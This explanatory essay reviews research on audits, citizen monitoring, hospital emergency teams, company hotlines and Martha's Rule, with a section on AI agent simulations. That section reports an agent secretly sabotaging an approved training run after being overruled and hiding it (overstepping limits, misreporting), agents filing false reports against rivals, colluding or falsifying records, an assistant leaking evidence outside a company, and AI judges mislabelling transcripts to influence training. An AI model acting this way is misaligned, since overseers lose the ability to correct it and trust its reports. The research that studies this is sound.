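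Villagers already had some formal power to stop this. The money came in three instalments, and an open meeting had to approve the accounts before the team could receive the next one. But only 30 to 50 people attended, mostly members of the village elite. Villagers consider it rude to attend without a written invitation, and the village head usually decided who was invited.

Olken ran two independent lotteries. The first raised the chance of a government audit from about 4% to certainty in 283 villages. The teams there knew before building started that auditors would come, inspect the road and the books, and read their findings aloud at a village meeting. In the second, 199 villages received several hundred extra invitations to each accounts meeting, and another 202 received the invitations with an anonymous comment form attached. People returned the forms to a sealed box, and a member of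 the research staff read out a summary at the meeting.

To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much material it contained. They also checked local prices and asked workers what they had earned. The researchers built four short test roads to learn how much sand and gravel normally disappears without any theft. The missing money was the difference between what the village claimed to have spent and what the road seemed to have cost.

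In villages without the extra audits, 27.7% of spending on the roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in audited villages. Depending on the calculation, the estimated reduction is between 4.8 and 9.1 percentage points, and the smallest estimate could be due to chance. Villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those that expected an audit only after construction. The audits therefore seem to have worked because officials expected them, rather than because an auditor caught a problem and made the team correct it.

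Auditors found some fault in 90% of villages, but most faults were procedural, such as missing receipts or a purchase without proper competing bids, and the auditors rarely had enough evidence for a prosecution. Officials had more reason to fear embarrassment at the meeting and the loss of their posts than prosecution, and the audits reduced missing money most where the village head faced an election within two years. In audited villages, the project was also 14 percentage points more likely to employ relatives of its head. Olken leans towards nepotism, which would have given officials another way to benefit, but accepts that the head may have hired relatives because they worked harder.

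The invitations raised attendance by about 15 people per meeting, or roughly 40%. Discussion of possible corruption became more common, and in villages with comment forms, meetings were more likely to take serious action, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back. But such action was rare to begin with, at about 3% of meetings, and the forms raised that by only 1.5 percentage points. Neither treatment clearly reduced missing money overall.

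Invitations to the meetings affected wages and materials differently, which the averages don't show. The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, though the lower estimate is only weakly significant. They did not reduce missing materials. A worker who attends can demand his own unpaid wages, whereas someone who exposes missing gravel takes all the trouble for a better road that benefits the whole village.

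Comment forms worked better when schoolchildren took them home than when neighbourhood heads handed them out. Missing money was roughly 5 to 9 percentage points lower with the school forms, depending on the calculation, while the other forms had no effect. The forms from neighbourhood heads also drew slightly kinder comments, although more money was missing in those villages. Olken infers that the heads gave them to people who already favoured the project. Anonymity protects the people who fill in the forms, but it doesn't stop village leaders from choosing who gets them.

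The trial lasted for a single building project, so it doesn't show what happens when the same auditors return every year and officials learn whom to bribe. The villages also started with more public scrutiny than most government projects have, so the extra invitations may have had less effect than they would elsewhere. Even so, the audits appear to have been worth their price, since each cost about $335 and prevented an estimated $468 of theft.

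Olken suggested that monitoring by citizens might work better for services such as medical care, where each person has a stake in getting what they are due. Two trials in Ugandan health centres tested this, with different results. In *Power to the People* (2009), the economists Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson studied 50 rural centres and randomly chose half for a programme in which residents received report cards on their centre's performance and met with staff to agree on improvements. A year later, patients used those centres about 20% more than the others, and deaths among children under five were about a third lower. According to VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?*, staff were also absent less, residents monitored them more closely, and the benefits persisted four years after the programme began.

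*The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2019) tested a programme closely modelled on that one in 376 centres across 16 districts. The programme gave residents and health workers information about local services and brought them together to write action plans (Innovations for Poverty Action, 2018). The results were much weaker than those of the earlier programme. The study found small improvements in the quality of treatment and in patients' satisfaction, but no effect on how many people used the centres or how many children died. It also found no sign that residents monitored or punished health workers more than before.

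Chance is one possible reason for the difference. With 7.5 times as many centres, the later trial could estimate effects about 2.7 times as precisely, other things being equal, because precision grows with the square root of the number of centres. Small trials are more likely to overstate the effects they detect, because only a large estimate can be distinguished from chance variation. The four-year follow-up makes a brief fluke less likely, but it covered the same centres, so any lucky imbalance between the two groups could have persisted.

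Conditions had also changed by the time of the second trial. *Does Bottom-Up Accountability Work?*, a brief from the research network EGAP, notes that child mortality in Uganda had fallen. There may have been fewer deaths that better attendance and simple treatment could prevent. Raffler and colleagues stress that these starting conditions matter in the final version of their paper, *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (2026).

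A third explanation is that residents increased their monitoring in the first trial but not in the second. The second trial therefore provides little evidence about what strong pressure from patients would achieve, though it does show that information and meetings don't reliably create that pressure. Both programmes depended on persuasion. A resident who found the clinic closed could complain at a meeting, but the meeting could not dock the nurse's pay.

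### Agreements and fines among equals

In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested Hobbes's view that agreements need an outside enforcer. They studied groups of eight students in a laboratory, who had no official to complain to. Each student repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource. The return from the resource fell as the group put more into it, so each student could gain by investing more while the group as a whole lost.

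The researchers varied whether students could talk and whether they could pay a fee to fine one another. The table shows the share of the largest possible gain that groups earned from the resource when each student had 25 tokens a round.

| Rules | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talking and no fines | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussions | 73% | 73% |
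| Fines without talking | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, with fines imposed by the researchers | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, with fines chosen by the group | 93% | 90% |

A single discussion more than doubled what the groups earned, although nobody could enforce the agreement. Fines without discussion improved the use of the resource somewhat, but the students spent so much punishing one another that they finished with less than groups that had no fines. Some students seem to have fined others in revenge. Without a shared plan, a student who received a fine could not easily tell whether it was given for overuse or just out of spite.

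Groups that discussed a plan and chose to have fines did best, and they used the fines sparingly. But there were only a few such groups, and because the lottery did not decide which groups adopted fines, those that did may have been more cooperative from the start.

The experiment is good evidence that norms can achieve a great deal among equals who talk face to face and can see whether the agreement is holding. The students all shared the losses from overuse, so they had an interest in agreeing to stop it. A purchasing manager who takes kickbacks has no such interest, and the clerk who discovers them usually can't meet with seven colleagues to settle the rules. The results for fines also suggest that when a reporting channel lets colleagues penalise one another, the penalties may do them more harm than the misconduct if they have not first agreed on what counts as a breach.

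### Unmade calls and unheeded warnings

The largest early test of hospital emergency teams examined the opposite situation, in which monitors could summon people with full power to act. The MERIT trial, which Ken Hillman and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2005, randomly assigned 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team, while the other 11 continued as before. As on the Canadian ward, staff at the 12 hospitals could call for help as soon as a patient showed one of a set of warning signs, or if they were simply worried.

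Calls for emergency help rose to 8.7 per 1,000 admissions in hospitals with the new teams, compared with 3.1 in hospitals without them. The main outcome combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care. It occurred 5.31 times per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.86 times without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among patients who showed a warning sign and later needed unplanned intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%.

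That 30% probably understates how often staff called in general, because it leaves out patients who recovered on the ward after a call and never needed intensive care. Still, on many occasions staff had a direct route to help and did not use it. Futility is a poor explanation, since the chance that a call would bring a team, *p* in the model of the decision to report, was close to 1. Staff may have missed the sign or thought it unimportant. They may also have worried about annoying the patient's own doctor, which would raise the cost *c*. The trial did not establish which reason mattered most. One later response in England, Martha's Rule, gives families as well as staff a way to ask for an urgent review.

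The trial does not prove that emergency teams are useless. Fewer of the relevant events occurred than the researchers expected, which made a real benefit harder to detect, and the hospitals had only a few months to change their habits. Rates of cardiac arrest and unexpected death also fell in the two groups combined during the study. The comparison hospitals already had teams for cardiac arrests, and some of their staff may have begun calling those teams earlier.

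Researchers who study software projects use the term "deaf effect" for cases in which the person in charge receives a warning but carries on anyway. It differs from the "mum effect", in which staff keep bad news to themselves. Michael Cuellar, Mark Keil and Roy Johnson studied the deaf effect in a laboratory exercise, reported in *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006). Participants played a manager with authority over a troubled project and received a warning about it. The researchers varied the credibility of the person who brought the warning, and participants were less willing to continue the project when that person was credible.

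This fits Near and Miceli's proposition that a credible reporter is more effective, and tests it when someone is deciding what to do. A company could respond by having warnings come from a senior tester with a record of being right, or by requiring the manager to answer each warning in writing. The experiment did not compare such remedies. Its participants also had nothing invested in the imaginary project. A real manager may have argued for the budget, promised a launch date and hired the team, which could make her less willing to listen.

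It is sometimes reasonable to continue after a warning, because large projects produce many warnings and a manager who stopped work for each one would never finish. An experimenter can write a scenario in which the warning is plainly sound, but in a real company someone has to judge at the time whether it is, and the manager who approved the project may be the wrong person to do it.

### From missed shifts to serious wrongdoing

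Authority made the clearest difference where the people who held it expected to use it. The charity applied its own pay formula, and Indonesian officials believed that auditors would come. In the Udaipur health posts, supervisors had the same information and formal powers but let absences go unpunished. Authority was limited in another way on the Australian wards, where a team ready to act couldn't help patients it never heard about. None of these studies gave some monitors stronger norms and others better access to authority, so they can't show which would have achieved more in the same organisation. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner came closest by combining talk and penalties, but the students in their experiments had no supervisor.

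Attendance is unusually easy to monitor. A nurse is either at her post or not, and a stamped register can record this every working day without anyone having to accuse her. A mistake costs her a day's pay and is easy to correct. Proving fraud, harassment or unsafe engineering usually takes a witness who can explain what happened, and the accused may hide evidence or retaliate. A false finding could end someone's career. A formula that works for missed shifts would therefore be dangerous for most serious complaints. It fits best where a machine can record the breach and the penalty is small.

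The Indonesian road projects are a closer match for serious wrongdoing because officials stole deliberately and hid the theft in the accounts. Missing money fell by less than a third even when an audit was certain. Researchers found the rest only by digging up pieces of road, and few organisations examine their own work so thoroughly.

The trials don't show whether supervisors would protect serious wrongdoers as the health centres protected absent nurses. Supervisors may have stronger reasons to do so if they share the profits or would lose their own jobs in a scandal. But a death or a large theft can also bring in police, journalists and courts, who took no interest in the nurses' absence.

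These experiments mainly measured whether monitoring prevented misconduct or harm, and much less often what happened after an organisation accepted a false result. In one trial, health centres approved exempt days, and the charity's staff could see from their own graphs that something was wrong, but nobody had both the power and the wish to cancel those approvals and recover the pay.

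## Experiments with AI agents

Researchers can run a simulated organisation of AI agents dozens of times, change one rule between runs and read everything the agents wrote. Nobody could do this with the health posts in Udaipur. The drawback is that the agents' behaviour depends on their training and the wording of their instructions, and they have no salary at stake.

### False reports as a weapon

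Ye and Steinhardt placed their agents in three kinds of competition:

- In the marketing setting, each agent advertised a product on social media, and 64 simulated users voted for the post they liked best. An agent's reward was its number of votes.
- In the chatbot setting, two agents answered the same request, and five simulated users chose the better answer.
- In the fishing setting, between 4 and 20 agents shared a lake that held 3,000 fish at the start. Each could take up to 100 fish a round, and the stock partly recovered between rounds. If fewer than 100 fish remained, the fishery closed for everyone.

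Each run had equal numbers of good and bad agents and lasted up to 15 rounds. The agents received rules adapted from real policies, such as Meta's ban on deceptive advertising. In any round, an agent could report another for breaking these rules.

The researchers made bad agents in two ways. They trained some on insecure code and bad advice unrelated to marketing, chatbots or fishing. They told others to win at all costs, and in the stronger versions they also hinted that reports could eliminate competitors or told the agents outright to use them that way. They trained the good agents on matching sets of sound code and advice, or gave them a friendly instruction to follow the rules and report violations.

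At first, any report immediately removed the agent it named. Even with this power, reporting failed in the marketing and chatbot settings, where it removed good agents nearly as fast as the specially trained bad ones. The bad agents filed many false reports in those settings, although their training did not involve reporting. One wrote that "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few threatened rivals or tried to recruit other agents to report them.

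In the fishing setting, the same trained agents filed mostly accurate reports. A marketing agent can gain votes when any rival is removed, honest or not, whereas a fishing agent gains most when whoever is emptying the lake is removed. Ostrom's irrigation farmers had a similar reason to watch the right person. But agents told to win at all costs filed false reports here too, and most of the participants were gone within three rounds.

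The trained agents are better evidence than the ones that received hostile instructions, because an agent that files false reports when ordered to has only shown that it follows orders. But the trained agents also had some prompting. In early trials of the chatbot setting, agents rarely considered reporting, even when an opponent's answer was plainly harmful. Ye and Steinhardt therefore told every agent to think about how to improve its standing and whether its last opponent had broken a rule. Pairing these instructions may have suggested abusing reports as well as using them honestly.

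### Checking reports and rating reporters

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four other ways of handling reports. In the simplest, a small AI model checked the accused agent's recent actions and removed the agent only for a clear violation. A harsher version also removed the reporter if the model rejected the report.

The other two versions rated each reporter's reliability. An agent with *v* confirmed reports and *f* rejected ones had a reputation of

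(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

A newcomer started with a reputation of 2/3. Each report added the reporter's reputation to a running total against the accused, and the checker examined the accused only when the total reached 2/3. One report from a newcomer therefore triggered a check, but a report from an agent whose reputation had fallen to 1/3 counted for half as much.

An agent can exploit this formula by mixing true reports with false ones, because two true reports make up for each false one. The last version limited this by counting each false report more heavily than the one before. The first counted as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9. After three false reports, an agent needed 36 true ones to bring its reputation back to 2/3, compared with 6 under the simpler formula. An agent that filed 300 reports and kept its reputation at 2/3 or above could include 100 false ones under the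 simpler formula but only 9 under the stricter one.

The table scores how well each method removed bad agents while sparing good ones. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher is better. The first three columns are for the specially trained bad agents, and the last three are for those explicitly told to abuse the reports.

| Response to a report | Marketing, trained | Chatbot, trained | Fishing, trained | Marketing, ordered | Chatbot, ordered | Fishing, ordered |
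|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| Reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Reputation with rising penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Removing false reporters worked best against agents that lied constantly, because each lie exposed them. With the trained agents in the chatbot setting, it did worse than chance. Good agents sometimes made honest mistakes, as did the checker, and either kind of mistake could get a good agent removed. Reputation with rising penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad agent that Ye and Steinhardt tested. That method never removed an agent for a false report, but it gave the agent's later reports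 less weight.

Small differences between these scores may be due to chance, since each configuration had only eight random starting points. When the researchers varied the size of the penalty, some scores rose and fell without a pattern. The abuse itself is a firmer finding, because it also appeared when they repeated the experiment with a second base model, GPT-OSS-120B.

The checker could stop an agent, but none of the methods let the agent appeal or let anything else in the system reopen the decision, so every wrongful removal lasted until the end of the run. A hospital that suspends a surgeon on a false report can reinstate her. The simulations therefore probably overstate the harm a false report does in settings where someone can quickly reverse the decision.

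### Written principles and enforced rules

A simulated market allows a more direct comparison between telling agents how to behave and penalising them when they don't. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put two AI agents in charge of competing firms that made the same two products. In each round, both agents chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as its total output rose. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but they saw past prices, outputs and profits.

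Collusion usually means that competitors coordinate to raise their profits at their customers' expense. Here the firms divided the market, with each specialising in one product and leaving the other to its rival. The researchers graded collusion in each run from 0 to 4 by how far the firms had moved away from the competitive outcome, in which neither firm could gain by changing only its own output. They didn't look for an agreement between the firms.

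One of the study's two measures sums the squares of the firms' shares in a product. An even split gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and a split of 95% to 5% gives 0.905, which is 81% higher. If competition would have produced the even split, the uneven one just passes the study's 80% threshold for severe collusion. The other measures how unevenly each firm divides its output between the two products.

The firms played under three sets of conditions, with 90 runs of each. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, each agent's instructions included written principles that forbade collusion and market division. In the third, a system monitored the market and applied published penalties.

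| | No rules | Written principles | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% of runs | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% of runs | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written principles contained a "must not" but no "or else", which makes them norms in Crawford and Ostrom's scheme. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used an extended version of that scheme to write the enforced rules, and each rule named the penalty for breaking it. Enforcement worked as follows:

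1. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, compared the firms' outputs with fixed thresholds and opened a case when it found signs of collusion.
2. The first penalty was a public warning, which cost the firm nothing.
3. If the signs continued, the firm paid a fine of 35% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. For repeated violations the rate rose to 75% and then 100%.
4. A firm that still persisted could be suspended, which forced its output to zero for a set number of rounds.
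5. Warnings and suspensions expired, and a firm that moved back towards competition for two rounds earned a credit that lowered its level of fine.

Both agents also received a notice each round with their current status, the penalties they faced and how to recover.

To deter a firm that cares only about profit, a penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it must at least equal the gain from colluding. If dividing the market adds $300 to a firm's profit and the system penalises it half the time, the penalty must be at least $600. The threat alone was seldom enough in these runs. The system took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. It suspended firms only 12 times and refused another 244 requests for suspension because the signs of collusion had not lasted long enough.

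The agents' response to the written principles depended on the model. With Grok-4 Fast running both firms, the average grade of collusion fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but with GPT-5 Mini it rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Each figure is an average of only 15 runs, so the rise may be due to chance. Enforced rules lowered the average in all six model combinations tested.

This is good evidence that a written prohibition can have little effect on agents whose instructions also tell them to maximise profit. It is weaker evidence about norms in general, because the prohibition was a paragraph in the agents' instructions, and the experiment didn't compare the enforced rules with a standard that agents had learned through training to follow as part of their usual conduct.

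The enforcement system also monitored the same two market features that the researchers used to grade collusion, so an agent could improve its grade by learning to stay below the thresholds while keeping prices high. Total profit fell by about 16%, which suggests a real change, but fines account for some of that drop. The notices may also have helped, since an agent told every round that it is under review has more information to act on than one with a fixed list of principles.

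The program monitored every output in this market, so nobody had to report anything, and complaints could not be lost or invented by a rival. The experiment therefore tests what happens after detection. Few organisations can measure fraud or unsafe engineering as easily as a program can measure output in a simulated market.

### Organisation charts and models

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, varied the structure of a government in which AI agents played institutions such as a treasury, a parliament or a court. The researchers counted a run as corrupt if another AI model found at least one clear case of bribery, theft, fraud, favouritism or similar abuse in the transcript.

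They wrote three templates, labelled communist, socialist and US federal. The communist template had concentrated executive power and a centrally planned economy. The socialist template had an elected parliament, a constitutional court and a formal role for labour organisations. The US federal template separated the executive, legislature and courts, and included an audit office. The templates are not models of real countries, and the rates below are not evidence of how real governments of each kind behave.

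| Model | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "US federal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that structure mattered more than the choice of model, except for models that broke the rules almost every time. Results on the study's broadest measure, which also counts abuses such as blocking an audit, support this for the first two models. On that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 10% of runs under the socialist template and 80% under the federal one, while the two models never differed by more than 48 percentage points under the same template.

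The conclusion is much less secure across all six models. Under the socialist template, the corruption rate in the table varies from 0% to 100% between models, which is more than it varies across templates for any one model. The researchers attribute the highest rates to more capable models overwhelming weak constraints, but the 4B model did worse than the larger 9B model from the same family.

Each cell is based on only 8 to 12 runs, and with ten runs, a single run moves the rate by 10 points. For GPT-5 mini under the communist template, the 95% confidence interval is 35% to 97%. The templates also differ in their number of agents (21, 23 and 28), roles and economies, so we can't tell which feature mattered. Rerunning GPT-5 mini without the political labels produced broadly the same failures, so the labels alone don't explain them.

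The researchers also wrote a short charter for the agents that banned bribes and collusion and required them to disclose conflicts of interest. They say light safeguards like this help in some settings but are unreliable against severe failures. They planned a comparison to isolate the charter's effect but list it as not run, so the study adds little to the market experiment's evidence on written principles.

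### When a complaint gets nowhere

Some agents in a Google DeepMind study objected to cheating by others, but their complaints went to a channel that nobody read during the run, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Other simulations have examined what an agent does after someone reads its complaint and rejects it.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case, set in a fictional research project. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the project's main research agent, objected twice that a training run would remove a model's ability to say it withdrew its consent. The project leader restricted where Gemini could post and told it the decision was final.

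The agent then reasoned that if it cancelled the run, the staff would notice and probably start it again. So it secretly replaced a file the run depended on, and the training appeared to succeed but left out the change the team had approved. The agent reported a normal result. It admitted what it had done only when the leader asked directly whether the summary had left out any local changes.

The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action once, and the other ten models never did. Open interference was more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 runs but told the team each time. Open interference still oversteps the agent's authority, but the staff can see it and overrule it.

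In the earlier model of the decision to report, a monitor could either speak or stay silent. An agent with access to the work can also change the outcome directly. If it puts great weight on the outcome and expects a complaint to fail, a stronger norm may make it more likely to interfere. For example, a clerk who can't stop a payment may only be able to complain, but an agent that runs the payment system could quietly alter the amount.

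The scenario doesn't prove that the rejection caused the sabotage, because every run included one. Testing this would require a second version in which the objection led to a guaranteed pause and an independent review, the kind of escalation channel that Francesca Gomez offered agents in a 2025 study. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that Gemini 3.1 Pro would have interfered even if the leader had answered politely.

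Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that produced failures, and they adjusted this one while testing it mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The rates are therefore not a valid ranking of the models or an estimate of how often sabotage would occur in ordinary use. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the situation might be a test. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so suspicion of a test doesn't clearly explain the result, but there are too few runs to rule out that explanation.

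In another scenario, the complaint reached people with ample authority to act on it. Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, the company that makes it. The assistant found old test results that suggested a safety claim about a new model was badly misleading. It told the person in charge of the tests, then the team leader, then the company's leaders. The leaders replied that they had seen the files and were confident in the claim, and the assistant accepted their decision.

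After the new model's release, the person in charge of the tests resigned and the old results disappeared from the shared drive. The assistant tried to email an outside audit team, but the system blocked the message. The assistant then gave the evidence to a frightened junior researcher and kept her informed of new developments. She posted a question for researchers at other companies, which the assistant had helped her word. It also warned her several times about the risk to her job.

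Leadership had read the complaint before publication and had the power to stop publication, so the channel met two of the conditions for an effective report. But the people who judged the complaint were also responsible for the claim, and the assistant had no authorised way to take it to anyone independent of them. Agents rarely leaked information themselves. They sent confidential information outside the company, or tried to send it, in nine of 260 runs with 13 models. The researchers could not reliably count how often agents coached a person to do so.

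Some agents never objected. In a third scenario, the founder of a failing company asked an agent to tidy up records that revealed a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered or created records that could hide the evidence in all 20 of its runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. GPT-5.5 did so in 13. In other runs it refused to help, and in at least one it warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. An organisation that relied on this model's norms could not predict whether it would help hide wrongdoing, refuse to help or report it.

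### AI judges that change their reports

AI companies also use models as judges to read and label transcripts of other models' conduct. These judges are assigned monitors, and their labels can determine what a person reviews or what a future model learns. Lynch and colleagues tested whether judges would label transcripts accurately when they had a reason to dislike the consequences.

The judges read 18 transcripts in which a model had refused an order on ethical grounds, such as one to help maintain a system for watching citizens. They had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no. The researchers told the judges that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used to train future models not to behave this way.

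Claude Mythos Preview gave the false label "compliant" in 85.6% of its 90 attempts. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that a "compliant" label would discourage the labeled conduct, the rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts were the same each time, so the stated use of the labels must have caused most of the change. Some judges noted the refusal in their reasoning, then wrote that an honest label would teach later models to obey harmful orders.

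The judges made these false reports to protect conduct that many people would admire, whereas the marketing agents made theirs to get rid of competitors. A person who relied on the judges' labels would still have wrongly believed that the models had obeyed.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was a stricter definition that counted any refusal as non-compliance, whatever the reason. Mythos Preview's rate of false labels fell to 6.7%, but in 75.6% of attempts it returned no usable label, mostly because it refused to choose one. The second kept the original definition and added a third label for declining the task. False labels fell to 4.4% for Mythos Preview, 16.7% for Opus 4.8 and 26.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had started at 82.2%.

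Judges from other companies gave far fewer false labels under the original instructions (11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro). But the researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so other judges might do worse on transcripts about values they tend to defend. The instructions also included a sentence spelling out the consequence, which a real task might not do. Without that sentence, Mythos Preview still gave a false label in 27.8% of attempts.

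The option to decline mostly replaced false reports with open refusals. None of the Claude judges returned the correct label once they could decline. A refusal is more useful than a false label only if someone looks into it. If the company's software discards unlabeled transcripts, the people in charge of training will never learn that the judge objected.

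## Records and surveys of reporting channels

Trials cover only organisations that agree to take part, and most end within a year or two. Hotline operators, hospitals and regulators keep records on many more people, and surveys can reach those who saw wrongdoing and told nobody. But good channels were not assigned to these organisations at random, so a difference between two of them may come from something else about how they are run.

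### Company hotlines

Many companies pay an outside firm to run a phone line and website where employees can report theft, harassment, false accounts and other misconduct. NAVEX Global, a large firm of this kind, let two professors, Stubben and Welch, study its records. For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), they analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. The records included how much information each report contained, how extensively managers reviewed it, how long the review took and how it ended.

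Companies whose employees filed more reports later had fewer government fines and lawsuits, and the amounts were smaller. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, cites this link in its advice on setting up internal channels. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) uses the analogy of a family whose teenager brings problems to the dinner table. It interprets a high number of reports as a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems before they turn into lawsuits.

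In an article on NAVEX's website, Stubben and Welch described leadership teams whose stated goal was to receive no reports at all. A company can reach that goal by not telling employees about the hotline, or by making them uncomfortable using it.

The link between reports and lawsuits may not be causal, because companies with busy hotlines differ in other ways. Stubben and Welch found that they were typically more profitable and had been in business longer. If well-run companies also tend to have busier hotlines, that could produce the link even if hotlines prevented no lawsuits. Suppose that 60 of 100 well-run companies have busy hotlines, as do 20 of 100 badly run companies. Suppose also that 10% of well-run companies and 30% of badly run ones face a lawsuit, whether their hotlines are busy or not. Then 12 of the 80 companies with busy hotlines face a lawsuit (15%), compared with 28 of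 the 120 with quiet hotlines (about 23%).

Researchers can adjust for a company's size, age and profit, but they can't easily measure how honest its managers are. Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a company that hears about harassment early might keep the case out of court either by disciplining the harasser or by paying the victim to keep quiet. NAVEX's customers had all chosen to buy a hotline, so the study compares busy hotlines with quiet ones and provides little evidence about companies that have none. NAVEX also had a commercial interest in a favourable result, though the study appeared in an academic journal.

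The number of reports is hard to interpret. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* notes that many reports could mean excessive misconduct, while few could mean that employees think reporting is futile. A company with 200 faults a year whose employees report 10% of them receives 20 reports, the same number as a company with 40 faults whose employees report half. If the second company receives 30 reports the next year, it may have had 60 faults and the same reporting rate, or it may have had 40 faults again and employees may have reported 75% of them because they had come to trust the hotline.

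A company needs a measure of wrongdoing that doesn't depend on its hotline, such as an audit of randomly chosen accounts or an anonymous survey about what staff have seen. The share of reports that investigators confirm can mislead. Suppose they confirm 15 of 20 reports one year and 24 of 40 the next. The share has fallen from 75% to 60%, perhaps because employees now report cases they are less sure about, but investigators have confirmed nine more problems.

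Companies' own estimates of how much their channels catch have a similar weakness. *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports worried insiders, cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by the compliance-software firm EQS. A third of those that had lost money through misconduct said their whistleblowing channels had uncovered over 80% of the damage. They could only count damage they knew about, so a company that had missed its largest fraud might have given the same answer.

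### Martha's Rule

Martha Mills went into hospital in England in 2021 with an injured pancreas after falling off her bike. She developed sepsis and died, aged 13. Her family had raised concerns that she was getting worse, but staff did not respond (NHS England, 2026). In 2022 a coroner ruled that Martha would probably have survived if staff had moved her to intensive care earlier. Her parents, Merope and Paul, campaigned for a way to get a second opinion quickly, and in February 2024 NHS England began to introduce Martha's Rule.

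Johnston (2026), in *NHS hails 'Martha's Rule' as life-saving after 12,000 staff raise concerns*, describes it as a direct route to a rapid, independent review. A call works roughly as follows:

1. A patient, relative, carer or member of staff believes that the patient is getting worse and that the team in charge has not recognised this or acted on it.
2. That person calls the hospital's Martha's Rule helpline.
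3. Clinicians from a separate team urgently review the patient.
4. They may change the treatment, arrange a transfer or deal with some other problem, such as poor communication.

Parents usually lack the standing that Near and Miceli thought a reporter needs, because a doctor can attribute their concern to ordinary worry. A parent who calls the helpline only has to say that her child seems worse, without diagnosing sepsis or persuading the consultant whose judgement she doubts. A clinician who didn't make the original decision then examines the child.

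The table shows NHS England's totals from September 2024, taken from its *Martha’s Rule Programme December 2025* and *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026).

| | To December 2025 | To March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 10,119 | 13,481 |
| Calls about acute deterioration | 3,457 (34%) | 4,336 (32%) |
| Calls that led to a transfer | 446 | 574 |

The 446 transfers include moves to intensive care, high-dependency units, specialist hospitals and specialist wards, so fewer patients than that probably went to intensive care. BMJ's *Martha's rule* reports that 1,885 patients had received some change in treatment by December 2025, including the 446 transfers. That is more than half of the calls about acute deterioration and about 19% of all calls. More than 6,000 other calls raised clinical, communication or coordination concerns, and NHS England says these led to improvements for patients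 and families.

The route for families and carers received 72% of the calls. Hospital staff made far fewer, but their calls were more often about a patient in danger. Health Business' *1,781 calls to Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* reports that 61% of the 1,781 staff calls up to February 2026 helped to identify acute deterioration. Staff may be better at recognising deterioration, or they may have other ways to resolve problems such as a missed appointment or a rude consultant. They already worked in the hospital and could speak to its doctors, yet they still needed the helpline.

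Subtracting one column of the table from the other gives 3,362 calls in the first three months of 2026, of which 879, or 26%, were about acute deterioration, down from 34% earlier. The scheme grew from 148 sites in July 2025 to 221 by March 2026, and newer sites may attract more calls about communication. Families may also have become more willing to call about less urgent matters. If clinicians spend much of their time on less urgent calls, a very sick patient may wait longer for a review, but turning those callers away could discourage parents whose concerns are justified.

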